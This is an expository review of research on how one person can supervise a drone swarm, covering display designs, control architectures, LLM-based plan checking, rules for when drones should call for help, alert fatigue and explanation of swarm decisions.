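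A command is therefore most valuable when the supervisor knows something the robots don't. Intervening makes sense for the ball in the valley, because the supervisor can recognise a problem that the drone can't. It makes less sense when a search line is ragged ten seconds after a new plan, since the drones may already be straightening it.

One safeguard is software that limits how much a person can influence the swarm. Ashcraft (2019), in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction*, built such software and found that it worked on simulated human input but not on input from real people. This suggests that testing a swarm interface without recruiting participants may not show whether it works for real users.

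### Two displays for 800 aircraft

A supervisor has to see what a swarm is doing to judge whether it needs help. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of showing this. One person supervised four simulated collectives of 200 aircraft each over a city. Like a bee colony looking for a new nest, each collective had to find the best site within 500 metres of its base, move there, and then repeat the process.

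Aircraft that had inspected a site returned to base and tried to recruit others. Once 30% of a collective favoured a site, the collective was committed to it, and at 50% it moved there. The supervisor had three commands. "Investigate" sent ten more aircraft to support a site, "abandon" made the collective ignore a site, and "decide" ended the search once a site had 30% support.

The individual-agent display showed every aircraft as a coloured dot. The abstract display replaced the dots with an icon for each collective, divided into quarters for the four states an aircraft could be in: uncommitted, favouring a site, committed or moving. Each quarter became brighter as more aircraft entered that state. Twenty-eight people used each display, and once a minute they had to answer a question such as "What collectives are investigating Target 3?"

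The first analysis used only the trials in which the aircraft could reach a consensus by themselves. People chose the best site in 88% of decisions with the abstract display, compared with 75% with the dots, and were slightly faster. They answered 90% of the awareness questions correctly with the abstract display and 65% with the dots. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the abstract display was better.

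In their simulations without a person, the collectives chose the best site about 74% of the time and took 4.8 minutes per decision. People watching 800 dots therefore sped up the choices but hardly improved their accuracy, while people using the icons raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

The second analysis, in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, covered the same 56 people and added their trials with a baseline model. In this model, the aircraft explored and assessed sites but could not build a consensus, so the person had to build it for them.

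| | Dots, consensus model | Dots, baseline model | Icons, consensus model | Icons, baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75% | 75% | 88% | 93% |
| Best site chosen, hard decisions | 66% | 61% | 81% | 88% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Awareness questions correct | 65% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| Questions about future states correct | 65% | 52% | 90% | 77% |

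Roundtree and colleagues expected the better display and the better model to make the best pair, but no combination was best on every measure. Icons with the consensus model were fastest, but icons with the baseline model were more accurate. The dots also had advantages, as people using them opened fewer information windows and gave fewer "abandon" and "decide" commands.

This contradicts the first analysis less than it seems to, because the icons still beat the dots on accuracy and awareness under both models. The new result is that operators are somewhat more accurate with the baseline model, where they do more of the work, but take over a minute longer on each decision. Roundtree and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to keeping the operator in the loop. Practice could also explain some of it, because everyone used the baseline model last.

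The comparison of displays is also weak because participants were not randomly assigned to them. Those who used the dots were at Oregon State University, and those who used the icons were at Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt group also worked with a third model, some of them before the consensus trials, which gave them extra practice. The 25-point gap on the awareness questions is probably too large for this to explain entirely, but its exact size deserves little trust.

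It is also unclear why the icons helped. By Roundtree and colleagues' measure, the abstract display was more cluttered because people kept so many information windows open, so reduced clutter probably doesn't explain the benefit. Perhaps people needed the numbers in those windows, since choosing a site depends on how many aircraft support it and counting dots is slow.

Other tasks depend on position. Roundtree and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did worse with abstract displays than with dots when they had to guide a swarm to a place or keep it away from one. In the valley, an icon reading "three searching, one tracking" would show the supervisor that something had happened, but the supervisor would need a map to see that the third drone was over a playing field.

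### What the supervisor can see and stop

*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) argues that central coordination makes real supervision possible. The supervisor can watch the plan as it changes, require approval for particular decisions, and send a correction to all the vehicles at once. If the central planner's logic is deterministic, investigators can also replay a decision and get the same result.

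Some researchers consider it virtually impossible for a supervisor to approve each decision in a decentralised swarm, and consider real-time supervision unsuitable, because people struggle to follow behaviour that emerges from many small reactions. The supervisor can still review what the swarm did, and can set limits before it starts, as in the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux describe.

The simulated collectives show how a stop order can fail. Aircraft received commands only at their base, as bees share news in the hive. Sometimes a few got lost when the base moved and kept exploring a site that the operator had told the collective to abandon. The operator could then see that support for the site was above zero and might repeat the order, to no effect. After a "decide" command, the operator had no further influence until the collective had moved. Designers of a real swarm would want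 an abort order that works at any time, and a display that shows whether every drone has received an order or it has only been sent.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich claim in their abstract that centralised control with backup nodes and mesh radio networks outperforms the alternatives "across all metrics". But they rate it medium for fault tolerance and robust communication, and rate decentralised control high for both. These ratings are judgements they drew from other studies, not measurements. They see a serious competitor in a hybrid, in which a central node plans the mission and the drones handle details such as avoiding trees, but they rate its human involvement as low as that of a fully decentralised swarm. That rating seems too low, since the supervisor of a hybrid can at least inspect and change the mission plan.

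For the valley, the choice between central and decentralised control depends on what happens when a drone loses its link behind a ridge. A central planner can show the supervisor exactly which strip the third drone should be searching, but a stop order still has to reach the drone. Decentralised drones can carry on without the link, even when the supervisor wants them to stop.

### Orders in ordinary language

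Researchers are also using large language models to turn speech or text into tasks for robots. The supervisor can type "check the stream, then the barn" instead of learning a menu of plays. But the sentence may be ambiguous, and the model may produce a plan the drones can't carry out, so something has to check the plan before they move.

SwarmChat relies on the user to check each command before sending it. The user enters keywords such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the software offers four possible commands, each with a score. The user picks one or writes another, chooses a robot and sends the command. The score measures how many words the command shares with the keywords, so it doesn't indicate whether the command is safe or sensible. In one logged example, the module that identifies the user's intention recorded "Patrol mode activated" for the command "run right". Eumi and colleagues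 tried the system with various keywords on three small ground robots and left a full user study to future work.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, add a formal check. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order in time. If r stands for "the casualty is rescued" and f for "a robot starts on the fire", the rule ¬f U r means that f may not happen until r has. The system works in four steps:

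1. Cameras and recognition software report what the robots have found, such as a fire or an injured person, and the operator can correct the report.
2. From the mission's rules, the software builds an automaton, which is a map of every order of tasks that the rules permit.
3. A language model breaks each task into steps and proposes alternative plans, and the operator confirms, changes or rejects them.
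4. An optimisation program assigns the steps to robots, and does so again when circumstances change.

The logic guarantees the order of the tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the information behind them is correct. If the software has reported the ball as an injured person, a plan to rescue the ball first still satisfies the rule. This may be why the operator's most frequent job in the main simulation was to identify and verify what the robots had found.

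That simulation had 40 robots of five kinds, 14 of them aircraft, in a chemical plant. The system handled 41 tasks in 11 minutes under a single operator. In a harder comparison with other planning methods, it completed 96% of tasks, while the next best method completed 76%. Methods in which a language model wrote each robot's actions directly completed less than 26%. When Chen and colleagues removed the human check from their system, the average number of finished tasks dropped from 98 to 57.

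The human check takes a lot of attention, though. Chen and colleagues counted 140 operations on the interface in those 11 minutes, or about one every five seconds, although they describe the operator's involvement as "sparse". Because of planning, the system took an average of 30 seconds to react to a new task, which is acceptable for a leaking tank but slow for a drone already chasing a ball.

In a test of workload, 18 volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, planned missions with the system and by hand. With the system, non-experts made a plan in 48 seconds instead of 101, and the plans were better. The abstract also reports a 49% reduction in "physiological stress", but in the results that figure is for the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. The reduction in stress, assessed from heart rate and skin conductance, is 11.2%. Another passage puts the reduction in workload at 11.5%.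 Workload probably fell, but planning everything by hand is an easy standard to beat, and a menu of prepared plays would have been a more useful comparison.

Chen and colleagues also ran the system on real robots, two drones and six ground vehicles, in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. The robots completed all eight tasks. Three operators shared the eight robots, and each intervened about 16 times in ten minutes. They averaged fewer than three robots each, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that performance suffers when one person supervises more than about three.

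Larger swarms may need a different arrangement of the language models as well as more operators. Li, An and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, review an experiment in which every robot had its own model and the models agreed on a plan by exchanging messages. This worked poorly beyond a few robots because the conversation became too long for a model to take in. With up to six robots, a central model did about as well as the better of two hybrid designs, but that hybrid did better on more complex tasks.

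None of these experiments measured how a supervisor's workload changes as the swarm grows. Chen and colleagues made their scenarios harder by adding fires, casualties and other features to the plant, but kept the simulated team at 40 robots.

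## When should a drone act alone, and when should it call the supervisor?

A supervisor who can't follow every drone has to rely on the drones to ask for help with decisions that need a person. If they call about everything, the supervisor has to make every decision and the requests pile up, but if they never call, the supervisor finds their mistakes only by chance.

### The calling rule

A drone should call when the harm a person would prevent, on average, exceeds the cost of the call. The harm prevented depends on how likely the drone is to be wrong, how often the person catches such errors and how much an error costs:

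Call if (1 − p) × h × L > c

Here p is the drone's confidence that it is right, h is the share of its errors that the person catches, L is the loss from an error, and c is the loss from a call, including the interruption and the time taken from other drones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mission loses 100 points for each error and 5 for each call, and that the supervisor catches 60% of errors. A drone that is 90% sure has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a call prevents an average loss of 0.10 × 0.6 × 100 = 6 points. That is more than the 5 points lost by calling, so the drone should call. At 95% confidence, a call prevents an average loss of only 3 points, so the drone should act alone. The break-even point is about 92% confidence.

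*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version in which the person is always right, so the threshold is 1 − c/L, or 95% with these numbers. A supervisor who misses errors makes calls less valuable, so the drone should call less often. In 1999, Eric Horvitz advocated this kind of reasoning about when software should act and when it should involve its user (cited in Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026, *When Should AI Agents Ask?*).

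A supervisor can also overturn a correct decision, for instance by calling a drone off the real hiker. If this happens in 2% of the cases where the drone was right, a call at 90% confidence loses 0.90 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.8 points. The call's value falls from 6 to 4.2 points, so it is no longer worth making. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers the case where the helper takes over the decision entirely. If we ignore the resources the agent would use in further work, the agent should hand over only if its confidence is below the helper's reliability minus c/L. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 85%, so a drone that is 88% sure should carry on even though the helper is slightly more reliable.

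Some errors are worse than others, so one confidence threshold won't suit every decision. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calculates thresholds for robots that can carry out, ask about or refuse instructions given in ordinary language. One example assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 to refusing a clear one. Asking has a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. When the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should act above about 95% confidence that it is clear, refuse below 40% and ask in between. When the only doubt is whether the robot can do the job, 67% confidence that it can is enough to try. By the same reasoning, a search drone needs less certainty to follow a possible hiker than to drop a first-aid kit near people.

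The share of errors a person catches is harder to set in advance, since it varies with the person and the problem. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's calling policy on 134 simulated explorations of tunnel-like spaces. From these past missions, the software learned to predict how much new ground the robot would cover alone and how much after a person intervened. It called less often than a fixed rule, which raised an alert when, for example, the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. In simulation and in a study with a physical robot, the learned policy improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts. It helped novices without making experts perform worse.

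Explored area is a convenient measure for a robot stuck in a tunnel, but it would be a poor one for the ball in the valley, because a drone also covers more ground if it abandons the real hiker and returns to its strip.

### Why confidence has to be calibrated

The rule assumes that a drone reporting 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls a model well calibrated when its confidence in an outcome matches how often that outcome occurs in the long run.

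Suppose a drone trained on summer images searches a snowfield, reports 95% confidence and is right only 80% of the time. With the point values above, each call would use 5 points and save an average of 12, but the drone doesn't call because its reported confidence is too high. An underconfident drone calls too often. If it reports 80% confidence and is right 98% of the time, each call uses 5 points and saves an average of only 1.2.

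Language models are often miscalibrated in this way. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them, all smaller or older than today's leading models, on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. In 66% of the combinations of model and condition, the model's behaviour implied more confidence than its accuracy justified. Averages can hide the problem, as they did for GPT-5-mini. The accuracy implied by its behaviour averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but under particular conditions the implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

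At the same level of accuracy, some models also called more readily than others. Two tended to act alone once they were slightly better than a coin toss, while four preferred to call even when they were more than 90% accurate. Telling a model how serious errors were helped mainly when it also reasoned at length. The two together raised the share of GPT-5-mini's choices between acting and calling that were right from 65% to 87%. One model trained to do the expected-cost calculation chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, as long as the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A drone in the field also lacks this figure unless someone has measured how accurate its predictions are.

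Engineers can correct a model's confidence after training by comparing it with results and rescaling it. In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) did this for assistive devices that predict a user's next movement, and reduced miscalibration by about a factor of ten without changing accuracy. But the correction may not work in a new setting. Derner cites a study in which corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another.

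The kind of confidence measure also matters in Derner's own system. One common method is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the matching answers. If all ten match, the count can't distinguish 92% confidence from 99%. For two of six model configurations, a system that used only this count to decide whether to act never carried out a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed the problem. On household instructions, the combined system had an average loss of 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. In two new robot domains, it was significantly better in only half of the comparisons, though never significantly worse. Derner tested the system's decisions on written instructions, and no robot carried them out.

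Another approach replaces the single confidence figure with a list of plausible actions. KnowNo, a planner from 2023, acts if only one action remains on the list and asks for help if several do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that KnowNo's statistical guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, which is less likely when each decision changes what the robot meets next. For example, a drone that wrongly follows a ball to the playing field will then see more balls.

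### When calls compete for one person

Even when each call is worthwhile on its own, too many calls can overwhelm a supervisor. Suppose each drone calls once every five minutes on average, and each call takes 12 seconds to answer. Twenty drones would then make an average of four calls a minute, which would take up 48 seconds, or 80% of the supervisor's time.

The supervisor still has 12 free seconds a minute, but calls don't arrive at even intervals. In the simplest queueing model, calls arrive at random and the time to answer them varies around an average. The mean wait before the supervisor opens a call is then the average answering time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the supervisor's time in use. With twenty drones, this is 12 × 0.8/0.2 = 48 seconds.

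| Drones | Supervisor's time in use | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 8 seconds |
| 15 | 60% | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 80% | 48 seconds |
| 24 | 96% | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 30 | 120% | Grows without limit |

A plain fan-out calculation would allow 25 drones here, because it assumes that they take turns calling the supervisor. With 30 drones, calls arrive faster than the supervisor can answer them, and in this model the queue never stops growing. In a real swarm, the queue would stop growing once most of the drones were waiting, since a waiting drone makes no new calls, but by then the search would have stopped too.

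A call therefore delays the other drones more when the supervisor is busier. In the same model, one extra call adds about 13 seconds to their total waiting time when there are ten drones, and about four minutes when there are twenty. If the longer delay raises the penalty for a call from 5 points to 10 in the first illustration, the break-even confidence drops from 92% to 83%. A busy supervisor should get fewer calls, and only about more doubtful or more dangerous decisions.

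The model also assumes that the drones run into trouble independently, but a single event can affect many vehicles at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

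Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, according to Fortune (2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. If fog caused a similar spike in calls from a drone swarm, the swarm could send one call about the fog instead of twenty about poor images.

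Drones can also shorten the queue by deciding whether to join it. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) borrows "balking" from queueing theory, where a customer sees a long line and walks away. A robot that balks carries on by itself instead of waiting idly.

Wang and colleagues add two options for software agents that put their questions to the same person. An agent can continue with other parts of its task while its question waits, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer. A drone might similarly continue its strip, take another picture of the object on the way back and cancel the call if the object turns out to be a ball. The value of another look falls with each failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the object can be identified from the air, and if it can, each pass has a 50% chance of success. By Wang and colleagues' formula,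 the first pass has a 25% chance of success. If earlier passes fail, the second has a 17% chance and the third 10%. Eventually, calling the supervisor is the better choice. A drone with plenty of other work can call early because it loses little while it waits.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy based on each task separately can always be optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on which others are waiting. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) describes a physical example from the San Francisco power cut, when some robotaxis blocked others, so remote workers might have needed to free particular cars first. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its score (lower is better) was within 0.07% of the best possible on average, and 18% to 31% below that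 of three common rules. But they assume that the person always answers correctly and that the software's chance of finding an answer itself is known.

### From a clue to a call in a search

Jane Cleland-Huang's group at the University of Notre Dame has applied such decisions to search drones. Its CAIRN system of 2025 scores a clue's relevance and its own confidence, updates its belief in different search strategies, checks for safety concerns and then chooses between acting, asking the swarm and asking a person. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, develop the idea by adding a separate check on what the language model proposes. In their version, a clue goes through these steps:

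1. A drone's vision software detects a possible clue, such as a backpack, estimates its location and sends a picture.
2. A language model describes the object, where it lies and what condition it is in.
3. The model compares the description with that of the missing person and rates the clue's relevance on a five-step scale from "none" to "very high".
4. The model proposes areas to search next.
5. It chooses whether the drone that found the clue should do the search, whether the task should go to the whole group, or whether an operator should review it.
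6. A separate program, which uses no language model, compares the plan with a map of where the person is likely to be. It accepts the plan, sends it to the operator or rejects it. A second check looks at the time and battery power the plan would use.

The map in the sixth step gives each small patch of ground a probability proportional to R × A. R measures whether the person could have reached the patch since the last sighting, and A measures how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. The program averages these probabilities over the unsearched patches in each area, then scales the averages to add up to 1, which gives each area a score. It rates a proposed area by its rank among all the areas and by its score divided by the best area's score.

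Suppose the scores are 0.5 for a trail, 0.3 for a wood and 0.2 for a stream bank. A drone finds a red mitten by the stream, and the language model proposes searching the bank. On the old map, the bank ranks last, and the ratio of its score to the best area's is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. But the clue should change the map. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe this update in words, and Bayes' rule is one way to calculate it. If the mitten is four times as likely to turn up there when the child is near the stream as when she is elsewhere, the bank's score rises to 0.8 before rescaling. Dividing the three scores by their new total of 1.6 gives 0.50 for the bank, 0.31 for the trail and 0.19 for the wood. The bank now ranks first, with a ratio of 1, so the program accepts the plan.

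The program accepts a plan only if it passes on both marks. If a plan falls short of that but reaches a lower threshold on either mark, the program sends it to the operator, and it rejects the rest. The thresholds drop when the map is nearly flat, meaning that no area stands out. The operator then sees some plans that the program would otherwise have rejected, but more plans also go through without review. Lowering the thresholds makes sense if all areas are about equally good, since a poor choice then makes little difference. It is more worrying if the map is flat because the program lacks information that the operator has.

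#### What the tests showed

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested the system on ten written search scenarios, five of them based on real searches. They varied the clue, the weather, the drones' condition and the time since the last sighting. The language model, GPT-4o, is now well behind newer models. It correctly judged whether the clue was relevant in 57 of 60 cases and dismissed a relevant clue in the other three. The causes included a bird that flew in front of the camera and the model's misinterpretation of campfire smoke.

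Without map updates, the program accepted 53% of plans for clues within the expected search area, sent 43% to a person and rejected 5%. For remote clues, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a person and rejected 44%. Updating the map raised the acceptance rate in both groups.

If twenty drones each found a relevant clue every ten minutes and referred 43% of these clues to the supervisor, one-minute reviews would fill 86% of the supervisor's time. Updating the map reduces this load but makes the check less independent, because the program updates the map only if the language model rates the clue as at least moderately relevant. If the model has mistaken a stranger's mitten for the child's, the map shifts towards the mitten, and the check then approves a plan based on the same mistake. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may overlap in this way.

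The tests also don't show whether the program referred the right plans, because acceptance rates don't measure whether an accepted plan would have found anyone. The group had integrated its earlier guardrails with real drones but has not yet flown the complete new system. Speed may also be a problem. Analysing a clue took 12 seconds on average, and the map check took from three seconds for about one square kilometre to a minute for 66 square kilometres.

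### What alerts do to a novice supervisor

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) studied the supervisor's side of a call. In the experiment, 22 participants, mostly students aged 19 to 28, watched simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already redirected it. A robot earned ten points a second on its path, five while drifting and none once it had stopped.

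Each participant did the task four times, for two and a half minutes each time, with three or six robots and with or without an orange warning icon beside the name of a drifting robot. Bahodi and colleagues excluded one participant who preferred not to intervene, leaving 21.

With six robots, the median number of complete stops was zero with warnings and two without. People redirected drifting robots about two seconds sooner with warnings, and the robots spent about 20 fewer seconds off their paths in total. With three robots, warnings made people about one second faster but did not significantly change the number of stops or the score. Participants also found looking for important information less tiring with warnings.

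With six robots, warnings added an average of only 172 points, when a perfect run would have earned 9,000. Errors did little harm in this task because people could quickly put a stopped robot back on its path. Two seconds would matter more for a drone heading for a tree.

In interviews, more than half of the participants said that with warnings they used the map mainly to steer robots back, instead of watching it, and waited for the next icon in the list. One person said they lost sight of the other robots because each time they dealt with a warning, they found another robot off its path. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that alerts can make supervisors lose their overview of the whole situation. They did not test situation awareness directly, so the size of the loss is unknown.

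*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026), a paper on drones for rescue work and infrastructure, likewise warns that strong alerts can improve short-term performance while narrowing attention. Some participants in the 2024 experiment suggested putting the warnings on the map itself, which would at least draw attention to the robots' surroundings. Another wanted to see how likely a robot was to correct itself. That is close to the calling rule, since a robot that will probably recover needs a person less.

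### False alarms and missed ones

The warnings in this experiment were always correct, but a drone will sometimes call the supervisor unnecessarily. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a swarm makes 1,000 decisions, and ten of them are serious mistakes. If the software flags 90% of the mistakes and only 5% of the correct decisions, the supervisor gets nine useful calls and about 50 useless ones.

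Bahodi and colleagues review studies in which false alarms reduced trust in a system. In one experiment they cite, about 81% of people who had seen no failures were willing to help a robot, compared with 59% of those who had seen it make two major errors. A supervisor who has dismissed 50 false calls may also dismiss the one about the hiker. Each false alarm therefore makes later calls less valuable, because it lowers the share of errors the supervisor catches in the calling rule. If that share drops from 60% to 30%, a call at 90% confidence saves 3 points instead of 6 and is no longer worth making.

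Raising the threshold for calls reduces false alarms, but drones then fail to make more of the calls they should. The most dangerous misses come from drones that are confident but wrong, because no threshold based on their own confidence will catch them. The drone chasing the ball may be 97% sure that it has found a person. A supervisor who has learned to wait for calls, like the participants who stopped watching the map, will assume from its silence that all is well. An independent check such as the one in the search system can catch some of these errors, provided it doesn't rely on the same mistaken evidence. The supervisor can also occasionally review decisions that no drone has called about, which would show how often drones are wrong without calling.

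The timing of an alert also matters. Among the studies that Bahodi and colleagues review, one found that an alert stops being useful if it comes too late. Another, on alarms that warn drivers of a skid, found that drivers had less confidence in a system with many early alarms than in one with late alarms, perhaps because the early ones seemed to be mistakes.

### When nobody answers

With a mean wait of 48 seconds, some answers will come too late to matter. Designers therefore have to set a default action and a deadline for each kind of call before the flight. In Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues' system, the drone continues its current task while it waits for an operator. This suits a possible clue, which will usually still be there later. If the drone finds a moving person, it might do better to follow them until somebody answers, since it can easily return to its strip. It should not drop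 a first-aid kit without the approval it requested, because it can't take the kit back.

Hovering in place uses up flight time, even though it seems cautious. For a drone that flies for 15 minutes on one battery, 48 seconds of hovering takes about 5% of the flight. A default that is safe for one vehicle can also be harmful when many use it at once. Koopman pointed out that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, and in San Francisco the stopped cars blocked the streets. Similarly, if twenty drones all fly home when a call goes unanswered, they could meet above the same launch point.

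A drone's call can go unanswered because the supervisor is busy or because the link is lost. The San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the roads. A drone needs an automatic acknowledgement that its call has arrived so that it can tell a long queue from a lost link. The supervisor also needs a regular signal from each drone, because a drone that has lost its link behind a ridge is otherwise as silent as one with no problems.

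Other drones can sometimes restore the link. In *FlyKites* (2025), a system for exploring with limited communication, some robots form a chain of radio relays after a request for help arrives. They go back to exploring when the task is done, and if several requests arrive, the operator decides which comes first. In the valley, one of the four drones could hover above the ridge and pass messages on, but its own strip would go unsearched while it did.

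If a drone can't reach its supervisor, it has to choose between acting and holding back. Under Derner's penalties, a robot that is unsure whether an instruction is clear or unsafe should act alone only above 95% confidence that it is clear, provided the robot can ask. If it can't ask, it should act above about 83%, because the penalty for an unsafe action is only five times that for a needless refusal. Losing the link therefore lowers the confidence the robot needs to act. Designers who want a drone to become more cautious when it is cut off have to raise the penalty for unsafe actions or forbid them outright without a link.

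## What should an explanation of a swarm's decision contain?

When the third drone leaves its strip, the supervisor may have any of these questions:

- What happened?
- What are the drones doing about it?
- Why are they doing this and not something else?
- How sure are they?
- What comes next?
- Do I need to do anything?

An explanation can leave out what the supervisor already knows. If the map shows the drone turning, the explanation can focus on why it turned.

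*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021), a set of slides on software that explains its own plans, gives a similar list: the goal, the chosen plan, the expected results, reasonable alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, and the effect of changing the priorities. The list omits whether the supervisor needs to do anything, which is probably the most urgent question for someone with three other drones to watch.

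### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information a display should provide about a machine into three levels. Level 1 is the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are. The levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows rather than what a display should provide.

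| Supervisor's question | Level | A possible answer in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | 1 and 2 | The camera software has detected a possible person |
| What are the drones doing? | 1 | Drone 3 is tracking the object while the others search |
| Why this and not something else? | 2 | The object is moving and could disappear under the trees |
| How sure are they? | 3 | 97% confidence that the object is a person |
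| What comes next? | 3 | Drone 3 may not finish its strip |
| Do I need to do anything? | Added in 2018 | Confirm or reject the sighting within a minute |

The question "What happened?" belongs to two levels because the detection is both part of the drone's present state and the main reason it turned.

In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues think a display can skip a level, and suggest that a person in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That would work for a message such as "Drone 1 is returning with a low battery and lands in two minutes", but badly for the ball, because the supervisor has to check the drone's reason for turning.

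A single confidence level is also not enough to answer "How sure are they?" The National Academies report, drawing on a model by Endsley and Jones, separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about the future, and about whether an action will work. In the valley, the picture might be blurred, the software might have misread a sharp picture, a real hiker might walk out of view, and tracking the hiker might not lead to a rescue. The 97% in the table covers only the software's reading of the picture. The message should state this, because a supervisor who takes the figure as the chance of a successful rescue will be far too optimistic.

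Chen and colleagues want people to accept a machine's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. They don't expect more transparency to produce more trust. If a display shows that the software often mistakes balls for people, the supervisor should trust it less. Chen and colleagues also list a case where the person rightly overrides the machine but replaces its decision with another mistake. For example, the supervisor might recognise the ball and then send the drone to a strip that another drone has already searched. A better explanation of the sighting would not prevent this, because the supervisor lacks information about the rest of the swarm.

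*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the model, keeping its three levels but adding information about who is responsible for which task and making communication two-way. In one of its examples, a plan depends on three constraints, and a person who knows that one no longer matters tells the software to ignore it. Similarly, the valley drones might be avoiding a quarry because of blasting that ended at noon. The supervisor can correct this only if the display shows the quarry as a reason for the route. More detail can also hurt. In one experiment, giving a clear reason helped, but adding an ambiguous time cancelled the benefit.

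### Interpretability, explainability and predictability

Researchers often use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, 2021) treats transparency as the general concept that covers interpretability, explainability and predictability.

A drone's behaviour in the valley can be interpretable, explainable or predictable without being all three. If a drone follows a simple rule, such as "track anything warm that moves", a person can understand how it works, so its behaviour is interpretable. A neural network that recognises people in pictures is much harder to follow, but the drone may still be able to give a reason for a particular turn, which makes the turn explainable. A drone's behaviour is predictable if the supervisor can tell beforehand what it will do. A drone that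 always tracks a possible person for exactly one minute and then returns to its strip is predictable, even if nobody knows what in the picture triggered the detection. Another drone might explain every turn accurately but still turn when nobody expects it.

When a supervisor is watching several drones, predictable behavior may save more attention than explaining the reasons for it, because the supervisor has fewer questions about a turn they expected. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes DroneResponse, pairs predictability with observability. For observability, the supervisor needs to know exactly what each drone is doing now, and predictability helps remove surprises about what it will do next.

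*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of human-swarm teams, lists explainability beside transparency and adds traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how the swarm reached a decision, using records that nobody can secretly alter. This addition is useful because an investigator may want every message the drones exchanged, while a supervisor would have no time to read them during the flight.

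### Why not something else?

To answer "why this and not something else?", the software needs an alternative to compare with. Garlan's slides describe a method for a robot that crosses a building and has to balance travel time, the risk of collisions and the intrusion of passing private offices. It works in four steps:

1. The planner chooses the route with the best overall balance.
2. The software picks something that could be better about this route, such as its travel time, and looks for the best alternative that improves it.
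3. It works out what the alternative would make worse.
4. It presents both routes and states that the improvement was not worth the drawback.

In one example, the robot chooses a corridor that takes two minutes and has a 5% chance of a collision over one that takes one minute and has a 20% chance. The comparison reveals a value judgement, that saving a minute is not worth the extra risk, and a person in a hurry may disagree. The method also avoids alternatives almost identical to the chosen route, because they would reveal little about the trade-off.

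For the third drone, the comparison might read: "Tracking the object will delay finishing the strip. Taking one photograph and flying on would avoid the delay but could lose a moving person." A supervisor who can see that the object is a ball knows there is no person to lose and can choose the photograph next time.

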